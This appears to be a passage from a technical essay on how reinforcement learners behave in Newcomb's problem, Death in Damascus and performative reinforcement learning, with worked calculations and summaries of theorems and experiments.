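The cycle depends on the learner updating only the action it took. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the cycle to the two estimates changing at different speeds, and exploration matters because it affects those speeds. They prove that in any game with a dominant strategy, a learner that updates all its estimates at the same rate learns that strategy, provided it keeps some probability of taking every action. A learner can equalize the rates by working out, after each round, what reward the other action would have produced against the same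 move by the opponent.

This is easy in Newcomb's problem. Once the learner has opened the opaque box, it knows that two-boxing would have paid 5 more than one-boxing with the same contents. Suppose that it updates both estimates on every trial, using the reward it received for one action and the reward it would have received for the other. If D is the estimate for two-boxing minus the estimate for one-boxing, then

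D becomes D + 0.1(5 − D).

D approaches 5 whatever the predictor does. Even if the learner starts with estimates of 9 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, two-boxing becomes the greedy action after ten trials and remains so. The learner's average reward is then 5.5 instead of 8.8.

This update rule compares the actions while holding the contents of the box fixed, as the dominance argument for two-boxing does. It correctly estimates the gap of 5 between the actions under every policy. The ordinary learner misestimates the gap because its estimates for the two actions come largely from different policies, and it earns more as a result.

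### Starting values

In the averaged calculation with ε = 0.1, the learner enters the cycle whenever it starts with a higher estimate for one-boxing. If it starts with a higher estimate for two-boxing, the result depends on whether that estimate falls below the one-boxing estimate before exploration lowers the one-boxing estimate too far.

| Q(one-boxing) | Q(two-boxing) | Outcome | Average reward |
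|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | Cycle | 8.8 |
| 9 | 8.9 | Cycle | 8.8 |
| 8 | 9 | Cycle | 8.8 |
| 8 | 14 | Two-boxing | 5.5 |
| 5 | 10 | Two-boxing | 5.5 |
| 1 | 6 | Two-boxing | 5.5 |

If the learner starts with estimates of 8 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing, it two-boxes for so long before the higher estimate falls that its estimate for one-boxing also drops below 6. If it starts with estimates of 1 and 6, they are already accurate for x = 0.1, so it has no reason to change.

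The row with 5 and 10 is important in practice because experimenters often let a learner choose at random at first and then reduce exploration gradually. Random choice means x = 0.5, so the estimates approach 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing. As ε falls, two-boxing remains the greedy choice, and the learner ends up taking both boxes on nearly every trial. A learner with the same final ε but high starting estimates could one-box most of the time.

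If both estimates start at zero, the first one or two actions can decide the outcome. Suppose the tie-breaking rule makes one-boxing greedy. If the learner one-boxes first, its estimate for one-boxing rises to 0.9 and one-boxing stays greedy. If it explores first, two-boxing pays 14 and its estimate for two-boxing rises to 1.4. Two-boxing is then greedy, and it stays greedy because one-boxing now pays only 1 when the learner tries it. The same happens if the learner one-boxes on the first trial and explores on the second. An average over many runs that start at zero would therefore combine two very different kinds of learner.

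A high learning rate makes it easier to move between the two outcomes. *Learned Collusion* (2023) follows two Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. They leave defection fairly often, but joint cooperation does not last long. In one run, both learners switched to cooperation at the same time after a long spell of defection. Their estimates rose, and cooperation alternated with disorganised play until the estimates dropped and another long spell of defection began.

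### Learners that stop exploring

A learner that never explores has only the policies x = 1 and x = 0. The box is always full when it one-boxes, so it receives 10, and always empty when it two-boxes, so it receives 5.

Suppose the learner starts with estimates of 6 for one-boxing and 8 for two-boxing. It takes both boxes and receives 5 each time, so after 11 trials its estimate for two-boxing has fallen below 6. It then one-boxes, receives 10, and one-boxes from then on. If it starts with estimates of 4 and 6 instead, it never one-boxes, because its estimate for two-boxing approaches 5 and stays above 4. In general, this learner ends up one-boxing if its starting estimate for one-boxing is above 5 or above its starting estimate for two-boxing.

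Bell and colleagues describe the policies that such learners can converge to with a property they call weak ratifiability. A policy π is weakly ratifiable if, in every state s, all the actions that π takes with positive probability have the same true action value q_π(a | s). Unlike strong ratifiability, this places no condition on actions that the policy never takes. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable because it takes only one action in each state. Always one-boxing and always two-boxing are therefore both weakly ratifiable, but no mixture of them is, because two-boxing has an action value 5 higher than one-boxing.

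Theorem 5 has the same conditions as Theorem 2, except that the learner's estimates need to become accurate only for the actions it takes infinitely often. If the learner's policy converges, the limit is weakly ratifiable in the states it visits infinitely often. A learner can therefore settle on one-boxing even if its estimate for two-boxing stays wrong forever.

Even this weaker condition can exclude the best policy. In an example by Bell and colleagues, a learner chooses between two actions, and p is its probability of taking the first. The average rewards are

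- first action: 1 − 100(p − 1/2)²;
- second action: −100(p − 1/2)².

The environment penalises the learner for moving away from an even mixture, and the first action always pays 1 more than the second. The best policy takes the first action with probability p = 0.505 and earns about 0.50. A learner that takes both actions infinitely often would learn the difference of 1 and move away from this policy. If it always takes the first action, it earns −24.

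Starting values also matter for learners with memory. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) let a single table of action values control both players, who each see the last pair of moves. The players begin by defecting and at first do not explore. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the players can still learn to cooperate if the starting estimates are optimistic enough. One condition is that the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must be higher than the value of mutual defection forever. With the payoffs of the running example and players that ignore future rewards (γ = 0), that value is 5, the same boundary as for the learner in Newcomb's problem.

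The players in this proof end up with a strategy called Pavlov, in which they cooperate if they both made the same move last time and defect otherwise. A second theorem extends the result to learners that explore, if the learning rate is small enough. In experiments, Q-learners with neural networks also learned to cooperate.

Pavlov gives the players a further reason to cooperate, because a defection leads to mutual defection in the next round. This future loss outweighs the immediate gain only if the players value the future enough. With the payoffs of the running example, the discount factor would have to exceed (15 − 10)/(10 − 5) = 1, which is impossible, so the proof does not apply to Newcomb's problem with these payoffs. Optimism still affects the outcome in a similar way.

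### What action frequencies can converge to

Even if the policy keeps changing, the share of trials on which the learner takes each action may converge. Bell and colleagues prove three results about these frequencies in problems with one state and γ = 0. They assume that the probability of taking a non-greedy action approaches zero, so the results do not cover the learner with a constant ε of 0.1.

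Let q_a(b) be the average reward for taking action b once when the policy is to take action a every time. In Newcomb's problem, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, the four values are

- q₁(1) = 10 and q₁(2) = 15;
- q₂(1) = 0 and q₂(2) = 5.

According to Theorem 7, all actions with a positive limit frequency must have the same q_a(a), the reward for action a when the learner always takes it. If exploration vanishes, almost all the rewards used to estimate such an action's value come from trials on which it was the greedy action. Its estimate therefore approaches q_a(a), and the learner would eventually stop choosing any action for which q_a(a) was lower.

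In Newcomb's problem, q₁(1) is 10 and q₂(2) is 5, so one-boxing and two-boxing cannot both keep a positive frequency. If the frequencies converge, the learner one-boxes either on almost every trial or on almost none. The mixture of 76 and 24 per cent at ε = 0.1 can persist only because exploration continues at a constant rate.

Theorem 8 says that if several actions keep a positive frequency, none of them can earn strictly more than every alternative under the policy of always taking it. Otherwise the learner might settle on that action and never have a reason to switch. Suppose the learner and its copy each choose a or b and receive a reward of 2 if they match and 0 if they don't. Always choosing a and always choosing b both earn 2, so Theorem 7 allows the learner to keep choosing both with positive frequency. Theorem 8 rules this out, because once the learner settles on a, trying b earns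 0.

Theorem 9 states when an action can have a limit frequency of zero even though the learner tries it infinitely often. Let U be the reward that the frequent actions pay when the learner takes them every time, and let b be the rare action. Suppose that almost all exploration of b happens while the policy is close to always taking one of the frequent actions. Then at least one of these conditions must hold:

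1. For some frequent action a, q_a(b) is no higher than U, so b looks unattractive when the learner explores it.
2. q_b(b) is lower than U, so b becomes unattractive once it is greedy.

If one-boxing is the frequent action, U is 10. The first condition fails because two-boxing while exploring yields 15. The second holds because two-boxing yields only 5 once the learner adopts it. Theorem 9 therefore allows a learner to one-box with a limit frequency of 1, even though its policy cannot converge to one-boxing (Theorem 2). If two-boxing is the frequent action, U is 5, and the first condition holds because one-boxing while exploring yields 0.

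The cycle shows how one-boxing can reach a frequency of 1. As ε approaches zero, two-boxing yields a reward of nearly 15 when it is exploratory and nearly 5 when it is greedy. With equal numbers of each, the average is 10, the same as the reward for one-boxing. The learner therefore follows each exploratory two-boxing trial with about one greedy two-boxing trial, so it takes both boxes on only about 2ε of all trials. This share approaches zero as ε does, and the average reward approaches 10. The policy still never converges, because it returns to two-boxing after every few exploratory trials.

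Theorem 9 does not guarantee this outcome, because the starting values can still lead the learner to two-boxing. The theorem also applies to learners like epsilon-greedy ones, whose policies are nearly deterministic at every step. The slowly cooled softmax learner, by contrast, ends at two-boxing.

### Death in Damascus under the two exploration rules

The choice between epsilon-greedy and softmax matters even more when the best policy is a mixture of actions. In Death in Damascus, an agent that chooses each city with probability one half earns 5, but an epsilon-greedy learner with a small ε cannot choose the cities with equal probability.

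Such a learner keeps switching cities and, by symmetry, should choose each about half the time, as the best policy does. But it earns much less because Death reads its current policy. With ε = 0.1, it escapes with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 and earns an average of 1.8 per trial, and this reward approaches zero as ε does.

Bell and colleagues ran softmax learners in a variant called Asymmetric Death in Damascus. Going to Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0 if Death is there too, and the other rewards stay the same. If y is the probability of going to Aleppo, the average rewards are

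- Aleppo: 5y + 10(1 − y) = 10 − 5y;
- Damascus: 10y.

They are equal at y = 2/3, which is the only strongly ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an average reward of 6.67. Bell and colleagues chose this variant because a learner with a high temperature mixes evenly between actions regardless of what it has learned. In the symmetric problem, this even mixing would be hard to distinguish from convergence to the best policy.

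In the experiment, the temperature on trial n was n raised to the power −k, so a larger exponent k meant faster cooling. A run counted as successful if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 trials. This threshold separates learners near the best mixture, where Aleppo yields 6.67, from those that always go to Aleppo and receive 5. Bell and colleagues tested exponents spaced 0.025 apart, with 20,000 runs for each. Between 0.5 and 0.55, they spaced the exponents 0.005 apart and did 510,000 runs for each.

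The learners converged reliably when cooling was slow enough. The success-rate curve has a kink at k = 0.5 that appeared consistently, and Bell and colleagues do not think it is an artefact. They also show the action probabilities in one run with k = 0.3, which they selected because it converged.

The kink may have to do with random errors in the estimates. To choose Aleppo twice as often as Damascus, a softmax learner needs its estimates to differ by 0.69 times the temperature, so the required difference shrinks as the temperature falls. The random error of a plain average shrinks in proportion to n^−0.5. If the temperature falls faster than that, a chance difference between the estimates can become large compared with the temperature, and the learner may then almost stop trying one of the cities. With k = 0.3, the temperature after 5,000 trials is 0.078, and a difference of 1 between the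 estimates would reduce the probability of the worse action to about 3 in a million. Such a learner has effectively stopped exploring, so under Theorem 5 it could settle on always going to Aleppo.

The frequency theorems imply a different result for an epsilon-greedy learner whose ε approaches zero. Always going to Damascus gives a reward of 0 and always going to Aleppo gives 5, so by Theorem 7 the learner cannot keep choosing both cities with positive frequency. If it keeps exploring and its frequencies converge, Theorem 9 implies that Aleppo is the only city it chooses with positive frequency. It then gets 5 per trial, while a softmax learner that cools slowly enough gets 6.67. In Newcomb's problem, the epsilon-greedy learner can do better than the slowly cooled softmax learner, getting nearly 10 in the cycle compared with 5.

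### Problems in which learning never settles

Slow cooling does not always make a softmax learner converge. Bell and colleagues prove this with an artificial example called the Repellor Problem. It has three actions in a circle, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. If any probability is below 1/4, the average reward for an action is simply the probability of the next action in the circle. If all three are at least 1/4, the action also earns a bonus of

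4 × 13³ × (its own probability) × (p₁ − 1/4)(p₂ − 1/4)(p₃ − 1/4).

The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each action with probability 1/3, so by Theorem 2 the learner could converge only to this policy. But the bonus favours whichever action is already more likely. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the three actions yield rewards of about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The learner therefore moves further towards the first action and away from equal probabilities.

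Theorem 6 states that the policy converges with probability zero. It assumes that the learner tries every action infinitely often and uses the same learning rate for all of them. It also assumes that a small difference between the estimated action values produces an increasingly large difference in their probabilities as learning continues, as it does for a softmax learner whose temperature approaches zero. The proof shows that differences between the estimates tend to grow near the even mixture, and that random variation in the rewards prevents the learner from staying exactly at that mixture.

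Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooled softmax learners do not converge in a simpler game, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, and its opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. Their evidence is five runs of a learner that estimates each action's value by its average past reward and has a temperature of 1/log t on trial t. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knows the learner's policy, some action-value learners do learn to play each move with equal probability.

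They also conjecture that in the loss-averse game, an epsilon-greedy learner's action frequencies never converge. Theorems 7 and 8 do not settle this. A learner that always plays the same move gets 0, because the opponent plays it too, while the move that beats it would win 1. Both theorems therefore allow all three moves to keep a positive frequency. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the learner stuck with one move for longer and longer periods before switching to another.

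An agent does better in this game if it fails to converge. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each move with probability 1/3. This policy wins, draws and loses equally often on average, and its average reward of −3 per round is the lowest of any policy. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 and one greedy move mostly draws against its own copy and loses only about 0.09 per round, whichever move is greedy at the time.

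## Using learners that adjust or score the whole policy

An action-value learner compares individual actions, even when the predictor it faces responds to its whole policy. A learner that works on the policy might seem to avoid this mismatch. Policy gradient methods, the most common learners of this kind, adjust action probabilities directly, in the direction estimated to raise expected reward. Bell and colleagues left these methods for later work, so the calculation below applies the standard one to their version of Newcomb's problem.

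### The policy gradient in the running example

Let a single number θ set the probability of one-boxing:

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)).

At θ = 0 the learner one-boxes half the time, and x rises with θ. A small increase in θ raises x by x(1 − x) times as much. Against a predictor that fills the box with probability x, the policy earns 5 + 5x, so the true gradient of the average reward with respect to θ is

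5x(1 − x).

This is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so a learner that followed it would keep moving towards one-boxing.

The learner does not know the formula 5 + 5x, so it has to estimate the gradient from its rewards. The usual estimator is REINFORCE (Williams, 1992), which uses the score of the chosen action. The score is the rate at which the logarithm of that action's probability changes with θ, and it equals 1 − x for one-boxing and −x for two-boxing. After each trial, the learner multiplies the reward by the score and a small step size η, then adds the result to θ. With these rewards, θ falls every time the learner two-boxes and never falls when it one-boxes.

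Leaving out the step size, the expected update is

x × (1 − x) × 10x − (1 − x) × x × (10x + 5) = −5x(1 − x).

It has the same size as the true gradient and the opposite sign. At x = 0.5, four outcomes are equally likely:

| Action | Box | Reward | Score | Reward × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | Full | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| One-boxing | Empty | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | Full | 15 | −0.5 | −7.5 |
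| Two-boxing | Empty | 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The last column averages −1.25, but the true gradient is +1.25. If η is 0.01 and the learner makes exactly the average update on each trial, x falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in about 270 trials and to 0.01 in about 2,200.

Practical versions of REINFORCE subtract a baseline from the reward, such as a running average of past rewards, to reduce random variation. This does not help here, because a baseline that does not depend on the current action leaves the expected update unchanged when the average score is zero, and here it is x(1 − x) − (1 − x)x = 0.

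Learners without action values can even earn less. The epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 could earn about 8.8 per trial because its old estimates kept bringing it back to one-boxing. REINFORCE has no such estimates, and at every x its expected update points towards two-boxing, which earns 5.

### The missing term

The policy's average reward is each action's probability times its average reward, summed over the two actions. Changing θ changes the probabilities and, against a policy reader, the average rewards too. REINFORCE accounts only for the change in the probabilities.

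The other part comes from the box being full more often. A small increase in θ raises the probability that the box is full by x(1 − x) times that increase, and a full box adds 10 whichever action the learner takes.

| Part of the gradient | Formula | At x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the action probabilities (REINFORCE) | −5x(1 − x) | −1.25 |
| Change in the rewards themselves | +10x(1 − x) | +2.50 |
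| True gradient | +5x(1 − x) | +1.25 |

REINFORCE omits the second row because the policy gradient theorem, which justifies the algorithm, sets that row to zero. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the assumption that only the policy depends on the parameters and everything else in the system is treated as constant. This is true in a Markov decision process, and it lets the learner improve its policy without knowing how the environment works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces REINFORCE, actor-critic methods, TRPO and PPO to the same theorem. Actor-critic methods use estimated action values in place of the raw rewards. If those estimates are accurate for the current policy, two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing and the expected update is again −5x(1 − x).

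Published theory confirms the missing term, though not specifically for Newcomb's problem. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) derive the gradient for environments whose rewards and transitions depend on the policy. Their formula adds two terms to the usual score term, one for the policy's effect on rewards and one for its effect on transitions. With one state and no need to discount later rewards, the transition term disappears and the formula gives the three rows above. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) adds a different correction to the policy gradient for a related case, in which a group's reward depends on another agent's changing policy.

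The closest experimental evidence comes from Alexander and colleagues' Tempting Button, where an agent loses reward in rooms without a button if it would have pushed one. Let b be the probability of pushing, set by a logistic parameter. The score term is +0.5b(1 − b), since pushing adds 2 to the reward in the quarter of rooms that have a button. The true gradient is −b(1 − b), because the policy's expected reward is 0.5 − b. By this calculation, policy gradient methods should learn to push, which fits the high pushing rates implied by the scores of A2C and PPO.

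### Predictors for which REINFORCE works

Against a fixed-accuracy predictor, each action's average reward does not depend on x, so REINFORCE's expected update omits no part of the true gradient. The table compares the two for the predictors already described. Every entry is a multiple of x(1 − x).

| Predictor | REINFORCE | True gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-accuracy, accuracy c | 20c − 15 | 20c − 15 |
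| Policy-reading, fills the box with probability x | −5 | 5 |
| Policy-reading, imperfect, accuracy c | −5 | 20c − 15 |
| Runs a copy that shares the agent's random draws on a share k of trials | 10k − 5 | 5 |

If the imperfect policy reader has an accuracy below 0.75, REINFORCE moves in the right direction, since two-boxing is then the best policy.

REINFORCE also does well against some past-choice predictors. When the predictor copied the agent's last choice and the learner could not see that choice, SARSA with a single state learned to two-box at every discount factor. REINFORCE can instead multiply each score by the sum of the discounted rewards that follow the choice. One-boxing lowers the current reward by 5 and raises the next trial's reward by 10, so its advantage is 10γ − 5, which is 4 at γ = 0.9. The learner moves towards one-boxing without remembering what it did, because the predictor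 responds to its actual choices and the later rewards reflect that response.

A longer record makes this harder. Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxing in the last 100 choices. Each one-boxing choice then raises the expected reward by 0.1 in each of the next 100 trials, because it raises the probability of a full box by 0.01. After discounting, these gains total 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 6.3 at γ = 0.99, compared with an immediate loss of 5. Only the learner with γ = 0.99 moves towards one-boxing, and it has to detect the gain of 0.1 per trial among rewards that vary by several units.

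In some problems with a policy reader, the omission affects only the speed of learning. In Death in Damascus, let d be the probability of staying. The expected reward is 10(1 − d) for staying and 10d for fleeing, so REINFORCE's expected update is 10d(1 − d)(1 − 2d). The policy's expected reward is 20d(1 − d), and its true gradient is 20d(1 − d)(1 − 2d), twice REINFORCE's expected update. Following either one leads to d = 1/2, the best policy.

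The difference comes from the payoffs when the forecast is wrong. In Death in Damascus, the agent receives 10 whether it stays while Death goes to Aleppo or flees while Death waits in Damascus. Swapping the agent's choice with the forecast leaves the reward unchanged, so changing the forecast's probabilities has the same effect as changing the agent's own, and REINFORCE captures exactly half of the gradient. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing with a two-box forecast pays 0, while two-boxing with a one-box forecast pays 15. Because of this asymmetry, the half that REINFORCE captures can point the wrong way.

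### Comparing policies instead of actions

A learner can include the missing term without knowing a formula for it. It follows one policy for a while, then a slightly different one, and compares their average rewards. This is the method of finite differences. For example, a learner at x = 0.5 might try x = 0.4 and x = 0.6.

| Policy | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
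| x = 0.4 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| x = 0.6 | 6 | 11 | 8 |

Under each policy, two-boxing gives 5 more reward than one-boxing, but the policy that one-boxes more often gets 1 more on average. Dividing that 1 by the 0.2 difference in one-boxing probability gives a slope of 5, and multiplying the slope by x(1 − x) gives the true gradient with respect to θ, +1.25.

This estimate requires many trials. A single reward at x = 0.4 or 0.6 has a standard deviation of about 5.5, so the learner needs about 240 trials of each policy before a difference of 1 in average reward is twice its standard error. Policies that are further apart need fewer trials. For x = 0.1 and x = 0.9 the difference is 4, and six trials of each are enough. But comparing widely spaced policies can mislead if the reward does not rise linearly with x. Against a predictor that fills the box whenever x is at least 0.5, x = 0.9 earns an average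 of 10.5 and x = 0.1 earns 4.5, but the best policy is x = 0.5.

Evolution strategies extend the idea to policies with many parameters. They add random changes to all the parameters at once, test each altered policy, and shift the parameters towards the alterations that earned more.

All these methods need the predictor to respond to each trial policy. Suppose the learner randomly picks a one-boxing probability of 0.4 or 0.6 for each trial, and the predictor knows only that the average is 0.5. The box is then full half the time under both policies, so the ranking reverses and the policy that two-boxes more often scores higher.

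| Trial policy | Reward if the predictor reads the trial policy | Reward if it knows only the average |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.4 | 7 | 8 |
| x = 0.6 | 8 | 7 |

Hiding the choice of trial policy from the predictor has the same effect as hiding the choice of action. The predictor responds to the learner's whole procedure, including the draw between 0.4 and 0.6, so the probability of a full box is the same whichever is drawn. Like REINFORCE, the learner then rewards whatever does best with that probability fixed.

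A past-choice predictor takes time to reflect a change in policy. With the predictor that uses the share of one-boxing in the last 100 choices, a learner might alternate between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6 in blocks of L trials, with L at least 100. For the first 100 trials of each block, the record still contains choices from the previous block. On average, the policy with x = 0.6 earns 8 − 100/L and the other earns 7 + 100/L, so the better policy earns more only if the blocks are longer than 200 trials. With blocks of 1,000 trials, the measured difference is 0.8 instead of 1. A learner that switches every few trials would rank the two policies wrongly however much data it collected.

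### Treating each policy as one arm

The learner can also choose from a fixed menu of policies and estimate the average payoff of each. If the menu is x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the policies earn 5, 6.25, 7.5, 8.75 and 10 on average. These averages never change if the predictor reads the policy the learner has selected, so the learner faces an ordinary five-armed bandit. Any standard bandit algorithm that keeps trying all five policies will find that x = 1 is best. Bell and colleagues describe this approach as the most common in earlier work on learning in Newcomblike problems, including Oesterheld's.

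A learner that can choose only x = 0 or x = 1 looks exactly like an action-value learner with two actions. The difference is in what the predictor knows. If it sees which of the two policies the learner has selected, it also knows the action, so it is a fixed-accuracy predictor with c = 1.

The learner can only find policies that are on its menu. Against the predictor that fills the box whenever x is at least one half, a learner with only 0 and 1 on its menu earns 10, while one that also has 0.5 earns 12.5. Finer menus soon become unmanageable in larger problems. With five probability levels in each of ten states, there are 5¹⁰ policies, or almost ten million, and the learner learns nothing about the others by testing one.

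### Predicting the value of an untried policy

A policy evaluation network removes this last restriction. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) train a neural network to predict a policy's total reward from a description of the policy. They note that an ordinary value function mixes data from many past policies without recording which policy produced which data. The epsilon-greedy learner's cycle depends on this mixing.

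The method has four steps:

1. Generate many policies, for example with random parameters.
2. Run each one and record its average return, the total reward per episode.
3. Train the network to predict the return from the policy.
4. Start from some policy and adjust its parameters in the direction that raises the predicted return, without running it again.

A neural network policy may have too many parameters to serve as an input. Harb and colleagues therefore describe the policy by the action probabilities it gives in a small set of artificial states, and they call this description a fingerprint. Training also adjusts these states to make the fingerprint more informative. In Newcomb's problem, which has one state, the fingerprint is just x.

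Harb and colleagues' simplest experiment used a problem with two states and two actions, for which they could calculate exact returns. They drew 40 policies at random, split them into training and test sets, and fitted a two-layer network. Its gradients closely resembled the exact ones, with a few differences near the edges of the policy space. They then moved on to balancing a pole on a cart and to a simulated swimmer. All of these problems are ordinary Markov decision processes, in which REINFORCE would also have the right expected gradient.

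The advantage should be greater for a policy reader. If the predictor responds to each policy in the training set, the recorded returns lie around the line 5 + 5x, whose slope already includes the missing term. Bell and colleagues mention the approach for this reason, saying that it avoids the problems of action-value learners in principle but that it remains to be seen whether it is practical.

The errors near the edges matter more in Newcomb's problem than in most problems, because the best policy, x = 1, is at an edge. Harb and colleagues also warn that step 4 can lead into regions where the network has seen few policies. They suggest following several candidates at once and checking from time to time that the real return is still rising. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States* (2022), the learner repeatedly runs the current policy,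 adds the return to its data, updates the network and then improves the policy, so new data keep coming from the region the policy is moving into.

Every method that relies on slopes fails under Nozick's clause about random choice, which leaves the box empty for any agent that randomises. The reward then falls as x rises, until it jumps at x = 1. Randomly drawn policies would almost never include x = 1 exactly, so a network trained on them would learn that one-boxing more often lowers the reward, and following its gradient would lead to x = 0. Finite differences between mixed policies would fail in the same way. A bandit with x = 1 among its options would find the best policy as soon as it tried that option.

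### An evolutionary model

Natural selection can also test whole policies, if each individual keeps one decision rule for life. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) models a population of predictors and a population of "predictees", whose members meet in random pairs. A predictor can tell what a predictee will choose by observing its type.

Albert and Heiner consider two types of predictee. Those that follow the Backtracking Principle take their own predictability into account when calculating expected utility, and they one-box. Those that follow the Disconnection Principle ignore it, and they two-box. Albert and Heiner conclude that evolution favours the Backtracking Principle if behaviour is predictable. They add a causal analysis to show that this result does not depend on unusual causal assumptions, such as that choices can affect the past.

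Selection could produce this result in the running example, where one-boxers receive 10 and two-boxers receive 5. If each type's number of offspring is proportional to its payoff, the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers doubles every generation. One-boxers that start as 1 per cent of the population become a majority after seven generations and make up more than 99 per cent after fourteen.

The argument depends entirely on predictors being able to observe each agent's type. If they instead filled the box with a probability equal to the population's share of one-boxers, both types would find it full equally often. Two-boxers would then always earn 5 more, and one-boxers would die out, even though the average payoff would fall as they did. A predictor that knows this share but not each individual's type has the same effect as one that knows the learner's average policy but not the policy being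 tried.

### Stable and optimal policies in performative reinforcement learning

Since 2022, researchers have studied the same difficulty under the name "performative reinforcement learning". Predictions or decisions are "performative" when they change what they are about. For example, Basu and colleagues describe a bank whose loan approvals change the population's wealth, and so the credit scores of later applicants. They credit Bell and colleagues with first proposing a setting of this kind.

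*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) distinguishes two goals. Let V(π, π′) be the expected return of policy π in the environment that policy π′ produces.

- A performatively optimal policy has the highest V(π, π), its return in the environment that it produces itself.
- A performatively stable policy π is at least as good as every alternative in the environment that π produces, so no other policy has a return above V(π, π) there.

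In a one-state problem, a policy is stable exactly when it is strongly ratifiable. With several states, a stable policy needs to choose well only in the states it can reach, while strong ratifiability can also constrain its choices in the others. In the running example, V(x, x′) = 10x′ + 5(1 − x), so the only stable policy is x = 0, although x = 1 is optimal.

Basu and colleagues split the shortfall of a policy into two parts, and the split explains why a learner can miss the better policy. For two-boxing compared with one-boxing, the parts are:

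- the gain from following the new policy in the old environment: one-boxing with an empty box earns 0 instead of 5, a change of −5;
- the gain from the environment's response: one-boxing with a full box earns 10 instead of 0, a change of +10.

A method that aims at stability considers only the first part.

Most early algorithms aimed for stability through repeated retraining. The learner deploys a policy, treats the resulting environment as fixed, finds the best policy for it, and repeats. In Newcomb's problem this leads to two-boxing in one round, because two-boxing is the best response to any fixed probability of a full box.

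In Death in Damascus, plain retraining never settles. It alternates between always staying and always fleeing. Researchers usually add a regulariser, a term that rewards or penalises certain policies to make learning more stable. Suppose the learner receives a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of randomness that is highest when the two actions are equally likely. The next probability of staying is then

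1 / (1 + exp(−10(1 − 2d)/λ)),

and retraining converges to d = 1/2 from any start if λ is greater than 5. The regulariser has to be strong compared with the environment's response, and the published convergence results contain conditions of this kind. In Newcomb's problem, the same bonus only leaves the learner at x = 1 / (1 + exp(5/λ)), always below one half.

Two recent algorithms aim to find the optimal policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) uses finite differences. Its algorithm changes the policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, measures the return of each altered policy in the environment it produces, and averages the results over many directions. It then moves the policy a step towards the action that scores highest in this estimate. The algorithm gives every action a minimum probability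 so that it can change the policy in both directions.

With their entropy bonus, the best policy in the running example is x = 1 / (1 + exp(−5/λ)), which is one minus the retraining result. At λ = 1, the best policy is 0.993, while retraining gives 0.007. For any λ above zero, the gradient is zero at only one point, so an accurate gradient method should find the best policy.

Chen and Huang's guarantee of optimality is much narrower than this, because it requires the regulariser to dominate the environment's response. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as in their paper, meeting this condition in the running example takes a λ so large that the best regularised policy one-boxes only slightly more than half the time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is not needed in the simple form of Newcomb's problem. The guarantee also requires many policy evaluations. Their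 number grows roughly with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes about sixteen times as many.

Basu and colleagues' algorithm, PePG, instead adds the missing terms to the policy gradient. It does not have to test pairs of policies, but it needs the derivatives of the rewards and transitions with respect to the policy. In the running example, the learner would have to account for the fact that raising x by a small amount raises both rewards by ten times as much. It cannot estimate this effect from the rewards of a single policy, so it needs either a model of the predictor or data from several policies.

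Their paper describes PePG as converging to performatively optimal policies, but its theorems leave a gap that further training does not remove. For general smooth environments, the bound on this gap grows as the rewards respond more strongly to the policy. With the running example's payoffs, the bound is at least 40, while the best and worst policies differ by only 5. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about Newcomb's problem, even though the gradient PePG uses points towards one-boxing at every x.

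Basu and colleagues found that PePG outperformed two algorithms that aim at stability, over 1,000 iterations and 20 random seeds. PePG reached an average return of about 18, and a version of it with an entropy bonus reached about 11. One of the other algorithms hardly changed its policy and stayed near 0, and the other improved little. They used a gridworld, a simple environment in which an agent moves between squares, and they call it the only benchmark available for performative reinforcement learning. No one seems to have run PePG or Chen and Huang's algorithm on Newcomb's problem.

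### Language models

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model by reinforcement learning on repeated Newcomb problems and reported what it converges to, either. Researchers have instead asked models questions about such problems. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems, by Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and others. A model's answers reflect the text it has read and its earlier training. It receives no rewards for them, so they are not evidence about what it would learn from a predictor.

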